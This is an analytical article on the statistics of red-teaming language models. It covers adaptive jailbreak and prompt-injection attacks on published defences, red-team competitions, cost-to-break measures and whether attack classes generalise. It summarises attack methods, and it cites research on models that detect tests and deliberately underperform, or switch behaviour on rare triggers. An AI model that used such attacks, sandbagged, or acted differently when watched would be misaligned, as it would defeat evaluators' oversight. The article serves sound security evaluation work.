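An expert who sends a hundred messages, each in response to the model's last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. The messages are not independent, because one bad starting idea may make all hundred fail. To run a second trial, the team must start over with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting messages as trials.

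Counting each campaign as one trial leaves very small samples. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, one failed campaign puts an upper limit of 95 per cent on the success rate of such campaigns, and five failed campaigns lower the limit to 45 per cent. A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if the team has good controls. If similar campaigns break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, two independent failures cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 81. Most of that strength comes from the team's results on other models, so a report that gives only the two failures omits the more important evidence.

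### Objections to the argument

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company. This matters little for the formulas, which Kaur describes as elementary and anyone can check with a calculator. The harm rates are a weaker point. Kaur assumed them because few estimates for leading models have been published, and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative".

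The choice to compare with a model half as risky also has little effect on the result. Against a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio of a clean result for a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is still weak evidence. Whatever the exact inputs, a test with 520 independent prompts can give useful evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but almost none about harms that occur once in ten thousand.

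A model that recognises tests is a more serious difficulty, because its test results may not show how it behaves in deployment. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model detects the test and behaves well for the whole session, all 520 results have that same cause, and another 5,000 prompts would add little. The positive control would not reveal the problem if the control model behaves the same way whether or not it is under test. The team would then overestimate how well its attacks can expose the real target's weaknesses, and give too much weight to the attacks' failure.

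Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly testing can mislead an evaluator who sees only a model's answers. The argument concerns a trigger, which is any input feature that is rare in tests but common in use and switches the model to harmful behaviour. The trigger need not involve deceit. For example, a self-driving car that developers tested mostly on dry roads may drive unsafely for a customer who lives where it snows.

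Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in half of all real conversations, and always leads to harm. A team that tests 520 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of never encountering the trigger and seeing the same results as it would from a safe model. The harm rate in real use is 50 per cent for the model with the trigger and zero for the safe one. By Srivastava's formula, any method of estimating that rate from the test has an average error of at least 12 percentage points on one of the two models.

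This bound applies to testers who draw their prompts at random. For adaptive testers, Srivastava's similar proof establishes only a negligible error. To prove a large error for them, Srivastava assumes that deployment contains a secret signal that testers have no practical way to reproduce. The theorems show what could happen, but not how often real models recognise a test or change their behaviour when they do.

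### Forecasting harms that the test did not find

Under these formulas, ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. Kaur writes that discovering a method that escapes this proportion would change what a test can establish. Several groups have tried to get more information from small samples. A null result records every failed prompt as a zero, although some prompts may have come much closer to success than others.

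Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used those differences to predict failures that a test was too small to reveal. They first estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. They then converted each of the ten highest probabilities *p* in the sample to a score, −log(−log *p*). Under a standard assumption from extreme value statistics, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 gives a forecast for the most dangerous prompt in the larger set.

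The researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, so that they could check forecasts from small samples against larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value for a forecast of 1 per cent could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

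For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular sentence per substance, which they could compute without sampling any responses. In a smaller test, they sampled real responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. Their predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half its tries were correct 75 per cent of the time in that test.

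Rare successes take many samples to detect. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 responses without a success to rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm that occurs once in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated probabilities of that size from 500 responses. They altered the model's internals to make it less likely to refuse, then sampled from the altered version and corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a success. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

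Sampling a model repeatedly can reveal harmful answers that don't appear in a single response. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to a version of Llama 3.1. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6 per cent with one response per request to 74 per cent with 10,000 responses per request. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobia, an ordinary paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28 per cent.

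These results do not overturn Kaur's conclusion. Reducing the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 is a large improvement, but it does not show that the number required grows more slowly as harms become rarer. The method also needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer has them, but an outside team testing a commercial chatbot usually has only the responses and must count successes.

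*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how often a model gives extreme responses without access to its weights. Testers score the severity of each response, keep the prompts that produced the worst ones, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after four rounds represent about one in 10,000 of the original distribution. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers.

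The method relies on a severity score that rises gradually, as the length of an answer does. Refusals may not provide such a score, because a prompt that nearly worked can produce the same refusal as one that was never close to working. Eshra and colleagues tested only excessive length and repetition, not jailbreaks. They also drew their prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

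Jones and colleagues likewise assume in their forecasts that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. For ordinary use, a developer can come close to meeting this assumption by testing on past conversations. It is harder to meet for attacks, because real attackers revise their prompts after a refusal, and the simulated attackers in the study did not.

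## Why passing a fixed set of attacks says little about a determined attacker

The team with the 520 prompts could truthfully report that it had tested the model against role-play. But a reader could not tell whether 130 prepared prompts had failed or a specialist had spent a month inventing characters and studying the model's replies. The two tests differ in adaptation, meaning how much the attacker knows about the defence, how much they see of its reactions, and how much they change the attack in response. They also differ in effort, which includes tries, time, money, computing power and skill. The team would need to report both for readers to know what kind of test it had run.

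Small changes to an attack can reverse a result. Circuit Breakers, a defence from 2024, trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Its developers tested it with an attack that leaves the words alone and changes the numbers the model converts them into. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler kept the same class of attack, made three modifications to it, and reached a 100 per cent success rate on both models the developers had released.

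### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues reached more than 90 per cent against most of the defences.

The researchers used existing kinds of attack. Each method repeats a loop of proposing attack texts, scoring the results and revising the most promising texts. In the gradient-based version, a program uses the model's internal calculations to find wording changes that help the attacker. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. In the search-based version, a language model also rewrites the best attempts so far, but it isn't retrained. For the human version, over 500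 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence, so none of the 12 defences faced all four.

They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a calendar or a messaging account. AgentDojo has a fixed template for prompt injections, and the table compares it with the search-based attack on two models. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any of its actions.

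| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
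| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard and MELON stopped the template completely, and the search still got past both in most cases. On GPT-5 Mini, the template never worked, even with no defence. Anyone who used it to test a defence on that model would have recorded a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. The undefended model serves as a positive control here, since the search showed that it has the weakness the template failed to find.

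Part of each gap comes from repeated attempts, since the template is a single text and the search could use up to 800 queries per case. But attackers can often retry too, and the median successful search took only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

The search also succeeded more often when the attacking model had details of the defence. On Meta's Llama 3.3, the success rate rose from 76 per cent with no information about MELON to 95 per cent with full details of how it works. A company that keeps its defence secret may therefore get a better test result than it would after a leak.

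In the 29 cases where the researchers could compare people with the search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each case and the search had only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two scored below the search.

### How far the result reaches

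Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's own test procedure. The figures show that the original evaluations were too weak, but a buyer should not use them to rank the 12 defences. PIGuard held up better than the other filters in the table, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent.

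An automated attacker may also learn to exploit the judge, which scores its attacks, rather than the defence. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but gave no evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

They left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside data. Most of their attacks would certainly have failed against these defences, because the planted text arrives too late to change the plan. Such designs suit only some tasks, but their omission means the study does not show that every defence breaks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that security claims for defences outside the model still rest mostly on fixed attack sets, and that nobody has yet systematically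 tested these defences with a range of adaptive attacks.

Later studies found the same pattern, though not always as strongly. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7 per cent with static attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On another model the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

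An adaptive attack can be weaker than a static one. The automated attack in *AutoDojo* (2026) restored substantial success rates against most defences that had stopped the static attack. But it did worse than the static attack against some weak defences, because every new injection had to differ from the examples the attack started with. An evaluator who runs only the adaptive test could miss an old attack that still works.

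Some developers now report both kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for resisting known injections through connected services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model that July, scored a perfect 1.000, which leaves no room to measure further progress. On stronger versions of the attacks, aimed at web search and other tools, Sol scored 0.910. In August OpenAI added an evaluation with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to discover new attacks.

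### An earlier case in image recognition

Image recognition researchers met this problem years earlier when they studied adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a program mislabels them. Nasr and colleagues, citing Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), among others, report that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated defences published at leading conferences. Training a program on a fixed set of altered images did not protect it against new ones. Generating new attacks during training did give meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack used.

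When a standard attack program finds nothing, an evaluator learns less about a language model's defence than about an image classifier's. Algorithms that needed little compute could break image defences more reliably than any person, so an evaluator could learn a lot by running one. The equivalent programs for language models are slow, need a lot of compute and are often less successful than skilled people.

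### A month of public attacks

Large competitions are one way to recruit skilled people. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and could revise their attacks after seeing the agents' responses. Automated judges scored the attempts first, and human experts decided appeals.

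More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. The organisers give a success rate of 12.7 per cent because they divided the successes by the number of user sessions instead of attempts. The rate is 100 per cent when counted by target behaviour, since participants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation. This last figure may matter most to the owner of an agent that can move money, because a thief needs only one transfer to go through.

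Attackers can also reuse what others have found. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. The models committed between 20 and 60 per cent of the violations with one query per behaviour, and most came close to 100 per cent with ten. Even attacks collected from an adaptive contest become a static test once they stop changing, and the organisers planned to keep their leaderboard private so that developers could not tune their models to it.

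Not every attack that works on one model works on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by a team from Gray Swan, Meta and other organisations, describes a later competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed commercial models. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

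### What expert hours measure

If determined attackers eventually break every model, the time they need can still distinguish a strong defence from a weak one, but their final success rate cannot. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI compared its tests of two leading systems released six months apart. It found a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in both. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The finished attacks worked about equally well, so a success rate would have shown little difference between the systems, even though the later one took roughly 40 times as long to break.

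AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but argues that safeguards can still be worth having because they delay misuse. Governments and others can use the extra time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard is a rough measure of how much it slows experts down, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

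However, one figure cannot represent a whole model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its defences, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. More recently, the Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The requests were different, so this does not show that chatbots have become easier to break since the test that took seven hours.

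Expert hours are also a rough measure. They leave out the years the expert spent learning the skill, as well as the tools the team had already built. Each figure comes from very few testers, and another expert might have succeeded by luck in the first hour. Automation can also replace some of the labour. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Evaluators who report expert hours should therefore also report the computing time and tools used in the attack.

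### When a limited attacker is the right test

Few organisations will face an attacker with unlimited resources, and a recipe site has little reason to pay for a test that simulates one. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences work at all, not how much computation it takes to break them. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but not if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day.

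That standard is reasonable for a paper that claims a defence is robust, but an organisation can make the more modest claim that its system withstood an attacker with a certain budget, provided that it states the budget and that the attackers it worries about have no more. Even Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the budget has to include the attacker's preparation. The job applicant with the invisible text can submit only one CV, but if the recruiter's software is on sale, the applicant can buy a copy and practise on it before applying.

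Researchers already make claims of this kind. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checks each response before the user sees it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three does not apply, because the attacker built each attempt on earlier ones, but the result still shows that this attacker failed when given 15,000 attempts.

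Measuring attackers' effort in money makes different kinds of effort easier to compare. As *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains, the research non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those two above $14,200.

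The test also shows how much skill matters when attackers use the same set of techniques. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks (about 6 per cent), while 500 combinations guided by experts produced 385 (77 per cent).

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 applies only to its own method of attack. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of the system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some of them within hours. Both results can be correct. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported, so FAR.AI probably tested a better-defended system, and FAR.AI used only public techniques. But a few hours of an expert's time usually cost much less than $14,200, so the figure may overstate the price of breaking the model.

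## Why four attack classes need not stand for the rest

Even a month of expert work on role-play tests only role-play. The team that used the 520 prompts tried only role-play, encoded text, translation and style instructions. Whether these four kinds of attack can support its conclusion that the model is secure depends first on what counts as one kind.

### What makes attacks one class

In a January 2024 summary, NIST sorted attacks on AI systems into four classes. An evasion attack alters an input to change the system's response, and a poisoning attack corrupts the data the system learns from. A privacy attack extracts information about the system or its training data. An abuse attack plants false information in a source the system will use, such as a web page.

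AutoAttack, a test for image classifiers that Croce and Hein published in 2020, also consists of four attacks. Two use the classifier's internal calculations to alter an image so that the classifier gets it wrong, but they measure progress differently. The third searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the fourth tries random changes and relies only on the classifier's output.

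NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker interferes with and why. AutoAttack's four attacks are all in one NIST class, evasion, and differ in how they search for an image that the classifier will mislabel. A developer whose classifier withstands AutoAttack could truthfully say that it resisted four kinds of attack, but the test covers only one NIST class and doesn't show whether poisoned training data would compromise the classifier.

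Lists for language models differ in the same way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) sorts malicious inputs into harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) also has four types: pretending, shifting the model's attention, claiming special privileges and appealing to ethics. These are rhetorical strategies, and all four belong under Fomin's single heading of jailbreaks. The team's four classes, which differ in the form of the text, also belong under that heading.

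Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define six categories by what goes wrong in the model, including leaking data, misusing tools and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Role-play is a way to cause a failure, and might cause several of the six, so it is not on their list.

Even with a principle for dividing attacks into classes, someone has to decide where one class ends and the next begins. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors on twelve "families" of attack, but three of them use the same paraphrasing method with different language models. Counting those three as one would leave ten families with the same prompts. The most useful classes for an evaluator are those whose members tend to succeed or fail together, because testing a few members then gives some evidence about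 the others.

### Where the inference breaks

Written out in full, the team's reasoning is:

1. The model resisted attacks from these four classes.
2. These four classes represent the others.
3. Therefore, the model resists attacks from the others.

The team has evidence for the first statement, within the limits of its prompts and effort. It has given no reason to believe the four classes represent the others. It could have done so by drawing them at random from a complete list, or by showing that all the classes depend on the same weakness. Teams seldom do either. They usually pick attacks they already know, attacks that take few resources to run, or attacks someone has published.

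Each of these habits can make a model look stronger than it is. Developers read the same papers as evaluators and can train a model to refuse the attacks in them, so it may resist published attacks better than unpublished ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) draws on a review of the technical documentation for every attack it includes, which typically contains the original academic paper. Using documented attacks is good practice for a benchmark others must be able to check, but developers have had a chance to prepare for most of them. A preference for attacks that take little effort to run tends to exclude long conversations and planted documents, neither of which the team tried.

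The supply of examples also limits what researchers test. Hawkins and colleagues divide their four types into 15 patterns, but used only five to test how their detector responds to unfamiliar attacks, because the others had too few examples. That was sensible for a statistical test, but a pattern may be rare in public collections because it is new.

A random choice would remove these biases, but it could still miss the most effective attacks. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 attack methods with 300 harmful requests on five small open models. On a version of Llama 3.1, the median method succeeded 4 per cent of the time and the best one 40 per cent. Four methods drawn at random from the 35 would leave out the best one 89 per cent of the time. The evaluation team also could not rely on the method that worked best on another model, because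 four different methods came top across the five models. An attacker has no reason to choose at random and can keep trying methods until one works.

### No successes in four classes

Suppose, generously, that the team did draw its four classes at random from a long list, and that 130 prompts are enough to tell whether a class contains an attack that works. Let *s* be the share of all classes that do. The probability that four random classes all fail is (1 − *s*)<sup>4</sup>. The 95 per cent upper limit follows as it did for the rule of three:

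(1 − *s*)<sup>4</sup> = 0.05, so *s* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 0.53.

The team's result is therefore compatible with a model that about half of all attack classes can break. (The shortcut 3/*n* gives 75 per cent, but is accurate only for larger samples.) The team would need to test 29 classes without a successful attack to bring the upper limit below 10 per cent, and 59 to bring it below 5 per cent.

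Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next class works, if every value of *s* between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the test. This probability is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two, which is 1/6 after four failures. On the same assumption, there is an even chance that at least one of the next five classes works.

With only four observations, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to shares near 0 and 1 and lowers the chance for the next class from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10. A reader who knows that AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested might reasonably start from a more pessimistic assumption than either.

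The result also depends on how the team counts its classes. Suppose a team tested all 15 patterns on the list by Hawkins and colleagues, which fall into four types, and had no successes. The same responses would give an upper limit of 53 per cent if the team counted four types, but 18 per cent if it counted 15 patterns. The lower figure would be justified only if patterns of the same type succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when three of them consist of telling the model that it is a superior, unrestricted or already jailbroken system.

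### What 520 prompts in four classes are worth

Treating the 520 prompts as 520 independent tests of the model's general security would be just as wrong. *Beyond AUROC* describes an extreme case. In a public collection of jailbreaks, all the prompts in one family contained the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests, but all the prompts still use the same form of attack.

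Statisticians who run surveys have a standard correction for this, because neighbours often give similar answers. Kaur applies it to red-teaming. If *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, the design effect is

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

A *ρ* of 0 means that one prompt's outcome gives no information about the others in its group, while a *ρ* of 1 means that they all succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. Kaur's groups are templates and families of paraphrases, but the formula also works for whole attack classes. With 130 prompts per class and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 13.9, and the team's 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 37.

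The table shows how the effective sample size changes when the team divides the same 520 prompts among more classes.

| Classes × prompts per class | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 130 | 227 | 37 | 8 |
| 20 × 26 | 416 | 149 | 39 |
| 40 × 13 | 464 | 236 | 74 |

Adding prompts within the same four classes would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 4/0.1 = 40, so even a million more prompts would raise it from 37 to just under 40. Spreading the original 520 prompts over 40 classes would raise it to 236, though writing 13 good prompts in each of 40 classes takes more skill than writing 130 in each of four.

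The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the team cannot check it against its own result. When every prompt fails, the outcomes don't vary, so the correlation can't be estimated from them. The team could estimate *ρ* on a positive control that some of the prompts break, but the correlation might differ on the real target.

Kaur also warns that the design effect is an approximation and that putting the effective sample size into the formula for an upper limit is only a heuristic. This heuristic would raise the team's limit on the average success rate from 0.57 per cent to about 8 per cent. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each class has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 3 per cent. The two limits differ by more than a factor of two, but both show that 0.57 per cent is far too low a limit for attack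 classes in general. Neither method can correct for a team that picked its four classes because they were easy.

The limit of 0.57 per cent can still hold for the four classes themselves, if the prompts are a fair sample of each. The team needs the correction when it extends its claim to other classes. Herbert Clark described the same problem in psychology experiments with words in 1973, and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". To test whether people read verbs more slowly than nouns, an experimenter might time 50 people on 20 words of each kind. The usual analysis treated the people as a sample but the 40 words as if they were the whole language. A significant difference then showed that other people would probably react to those words in the same way, but not that other words would produce the same difference. Clark wanted experimenters to treat the words as a sample too.

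The team commits the same fallacy if it treats its prompts as a sample and its four classes as the complete set, then draws a conclusion about all attacks. Clark's remedy assumes that the words are a random sample, but experimenters usually choose them by hand, and the same weakness carries over to adversarial evaluations.

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s, separates the sources of error so that a tester can see which one to reduce. A pupil's essay mark depends on the topic as well as the examiner, and hiring ten more examiners won't help if the pupil was lucky with the topic. For *k* classes with *m* prompts each, the error variance of the average success rate is

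*σ*<sub>C</sub><sup>2</sup>/*k* + *σ*<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup>/(*km*),

where *σ*<sub>C</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance between classes and *σ*<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup> the variance between prompts in the same class. This is the design effect in another form, since *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between classes. Adding prompts to each class shrinks only the part of the error that comes from prompts. To shrink the part that comes from classes, the team has to test more of them.

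### Experiments with held-out classes

Researchers can test directly whether some attack classes stand for others. They build a defence using all but one class, then see how well it works against the class they left out.

An early example comes from image recognition. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to resist one kind of attack and tested them on six others, including artificial fog and snow. They scored each classifier on a scale where 100 matches the best results that training on the tested attack could achieve. A classifier with no such training averaged 14.0 on the six unfamiliar attacks. The best classifier trained on a single attack averaged 50.7 on them, against 88.5 on the attack it had trained on, which limits the total change to an image, so only part of the resistance carried over. Training on two attacks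 at once took twice the computing power and raised the average only to 50.9.

In another series, Kang and colleagues trained classifiers on increasingly strong versions of an attack that limits the change to any single pixel. As the strength of the training attack quadrupled, the score on that attack rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average on the six unfamiliar attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8. An evaluator who tested only the familiar attack would have reported progress and missed the decline on the others.

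Recent studies of language models mostly test detectors, programs that flag malicious prompts, rather than the model's own refusals. Their results show how much attack classes resemble one another, but are only indirect evidence of whether a model that resists four classes will resist a fifth.

Two of these studies found that detection carried over well. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a system prompt. When the researchers held out each of four attack families in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98 per cent of the held-out prompts, with no false alarms. But all four families pursue the same narrow goal and differ only in their methods.

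Hawkins and colleagues held out each of five jailbreak patterns in turn from their detector's training data. The detector caught at least 96 per cent of the prompts in four of the patterns and 92 per cent of the ethical appeals, which were the least like anything else in the data. Three of the other patterns involve claims of special privilege, so when one of these was held out, the detector still trained on the other two. Classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80 per cent had assigned many of the labels, so the training data may also have included some prompts from the held-out patterns.

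Fomin's larger study had less encouraging results. It used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and a detector that reads a model's internal activity. On Llama 3.1, when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the detector ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6 per cent of the time. When Fomin tested it on datasets left out of training, the figure fell to 91.2 per cent, still far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

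Fomin then held out whole classes. The detector's accuracy on harmful requests dropped from 71.1 per cent, with only the tested dataset missing from training, to 44.6 per cent with the whole class missing. Accuracy fell only from 70.8 to 69.8 per cent on jailbreaks, and from 62.3 to 61.6 per cent on indirect prompt injections. These small drops could mean that the two classes share a great deal with the others, or that datasets within each class have so little in common that training on one hardly helps with the next.

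Other figures from the study support the second explanation. With a single dataset held out, accuracy was 98.9 per cent on one set of indirect injections and about 63 per cent on another, and 90.8 and 42.8 per cent on the two sets of harmful requests. Fomin attributes much of the spread to differences in formatting and style. If so, a buyer learns little from a report that a system "was tested against prompt injection" unless the report names the dataset. Results also varied between models. The detector caught 98.9 per cent of the first set of injections on Llama 3.1 but none of them on a small Qwen model.

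Commercial and public filters show even larger differences between classes. Fomin measured how many attacks of each kind two filters from Meta detected:

| Attack class | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Extraction of hidden information | 100% | 15.2% |

Testing LlamaGuard only on harmful requests, or PromptGuard 2 only on extraction, would have produced an excellent result but almost no evidence about the attacks in the other rows. LlamaGuard scored high on harmful requests because Meta trained it to detect them in conversation. A product's developers are likely to have good tests for the attacks they built it to stop, so its results on those attacks are a poor guide to how it handles others.

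### If the classes share one weakness

The calculations above treat attack classes as unrelated, but many of them may cause the same failure. If role-play, encoded text and translation all work by stopping the model from recognising a request as harmful, then a model that still recognises it in all three cases has some general ability that should help against a fourth disguise. Kirch and colleagues call this idea the universality hypothesis. If it is correct, a few well-chosen classes could support a broad conclusion, and the upper limit of 53 per cent would be much too pessimistic.

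Several findings support this idea. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to refusal. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the attack that suppressed refusals from inside the model worked far better than GCG. Researchers have also trained models to keep refusing while this direction is suppressed, and the models became more robust to a range of attacks. The partial transfer that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers is further evidence.

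Kirch and colleagues tested the hypothesis with probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity before it answers and predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. Probes trained on examples of every attack method were right at least 70 per cent of the time, and over 80 per cent on three of the five models. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left one at a time out of the training data. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70 per cent, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which the probes were consistently better at predicting the success of unfamiliar methods. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

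Their result is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, but it is not conclusive. A probe may fail on a new attack method because it learned incidental features of the old ones, as Fomin's detectors seem to have done. The probes read the model's state at the end of the prompt, so they could miss a failure that different attacks share once the model starts to answer. All five models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters.

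Even if all jailbreaks exploited the same weakness, some other classes of attack would not depend on it. The job applicant's invisible text is an instruction to approve a CV, which the recruiter wants the model to do for good candidates. The instruction is not inherently harmful, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still follow it. Evidence about refusal is also irrelevant if someone has poisoned the training data, because the attack may have changed what the model refuses.

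Evaluators would need results from many models to show that resistance to the first four attack classes carries over to the fifth. They could run all five classes on 20 models and check whether those that resist the first four also tend to resist the fifth. A clean result on four classes helps to predict the fifth for a similar model only if that pattern holds. The team's evaluation can't provide this evidence, because it covers only one model.

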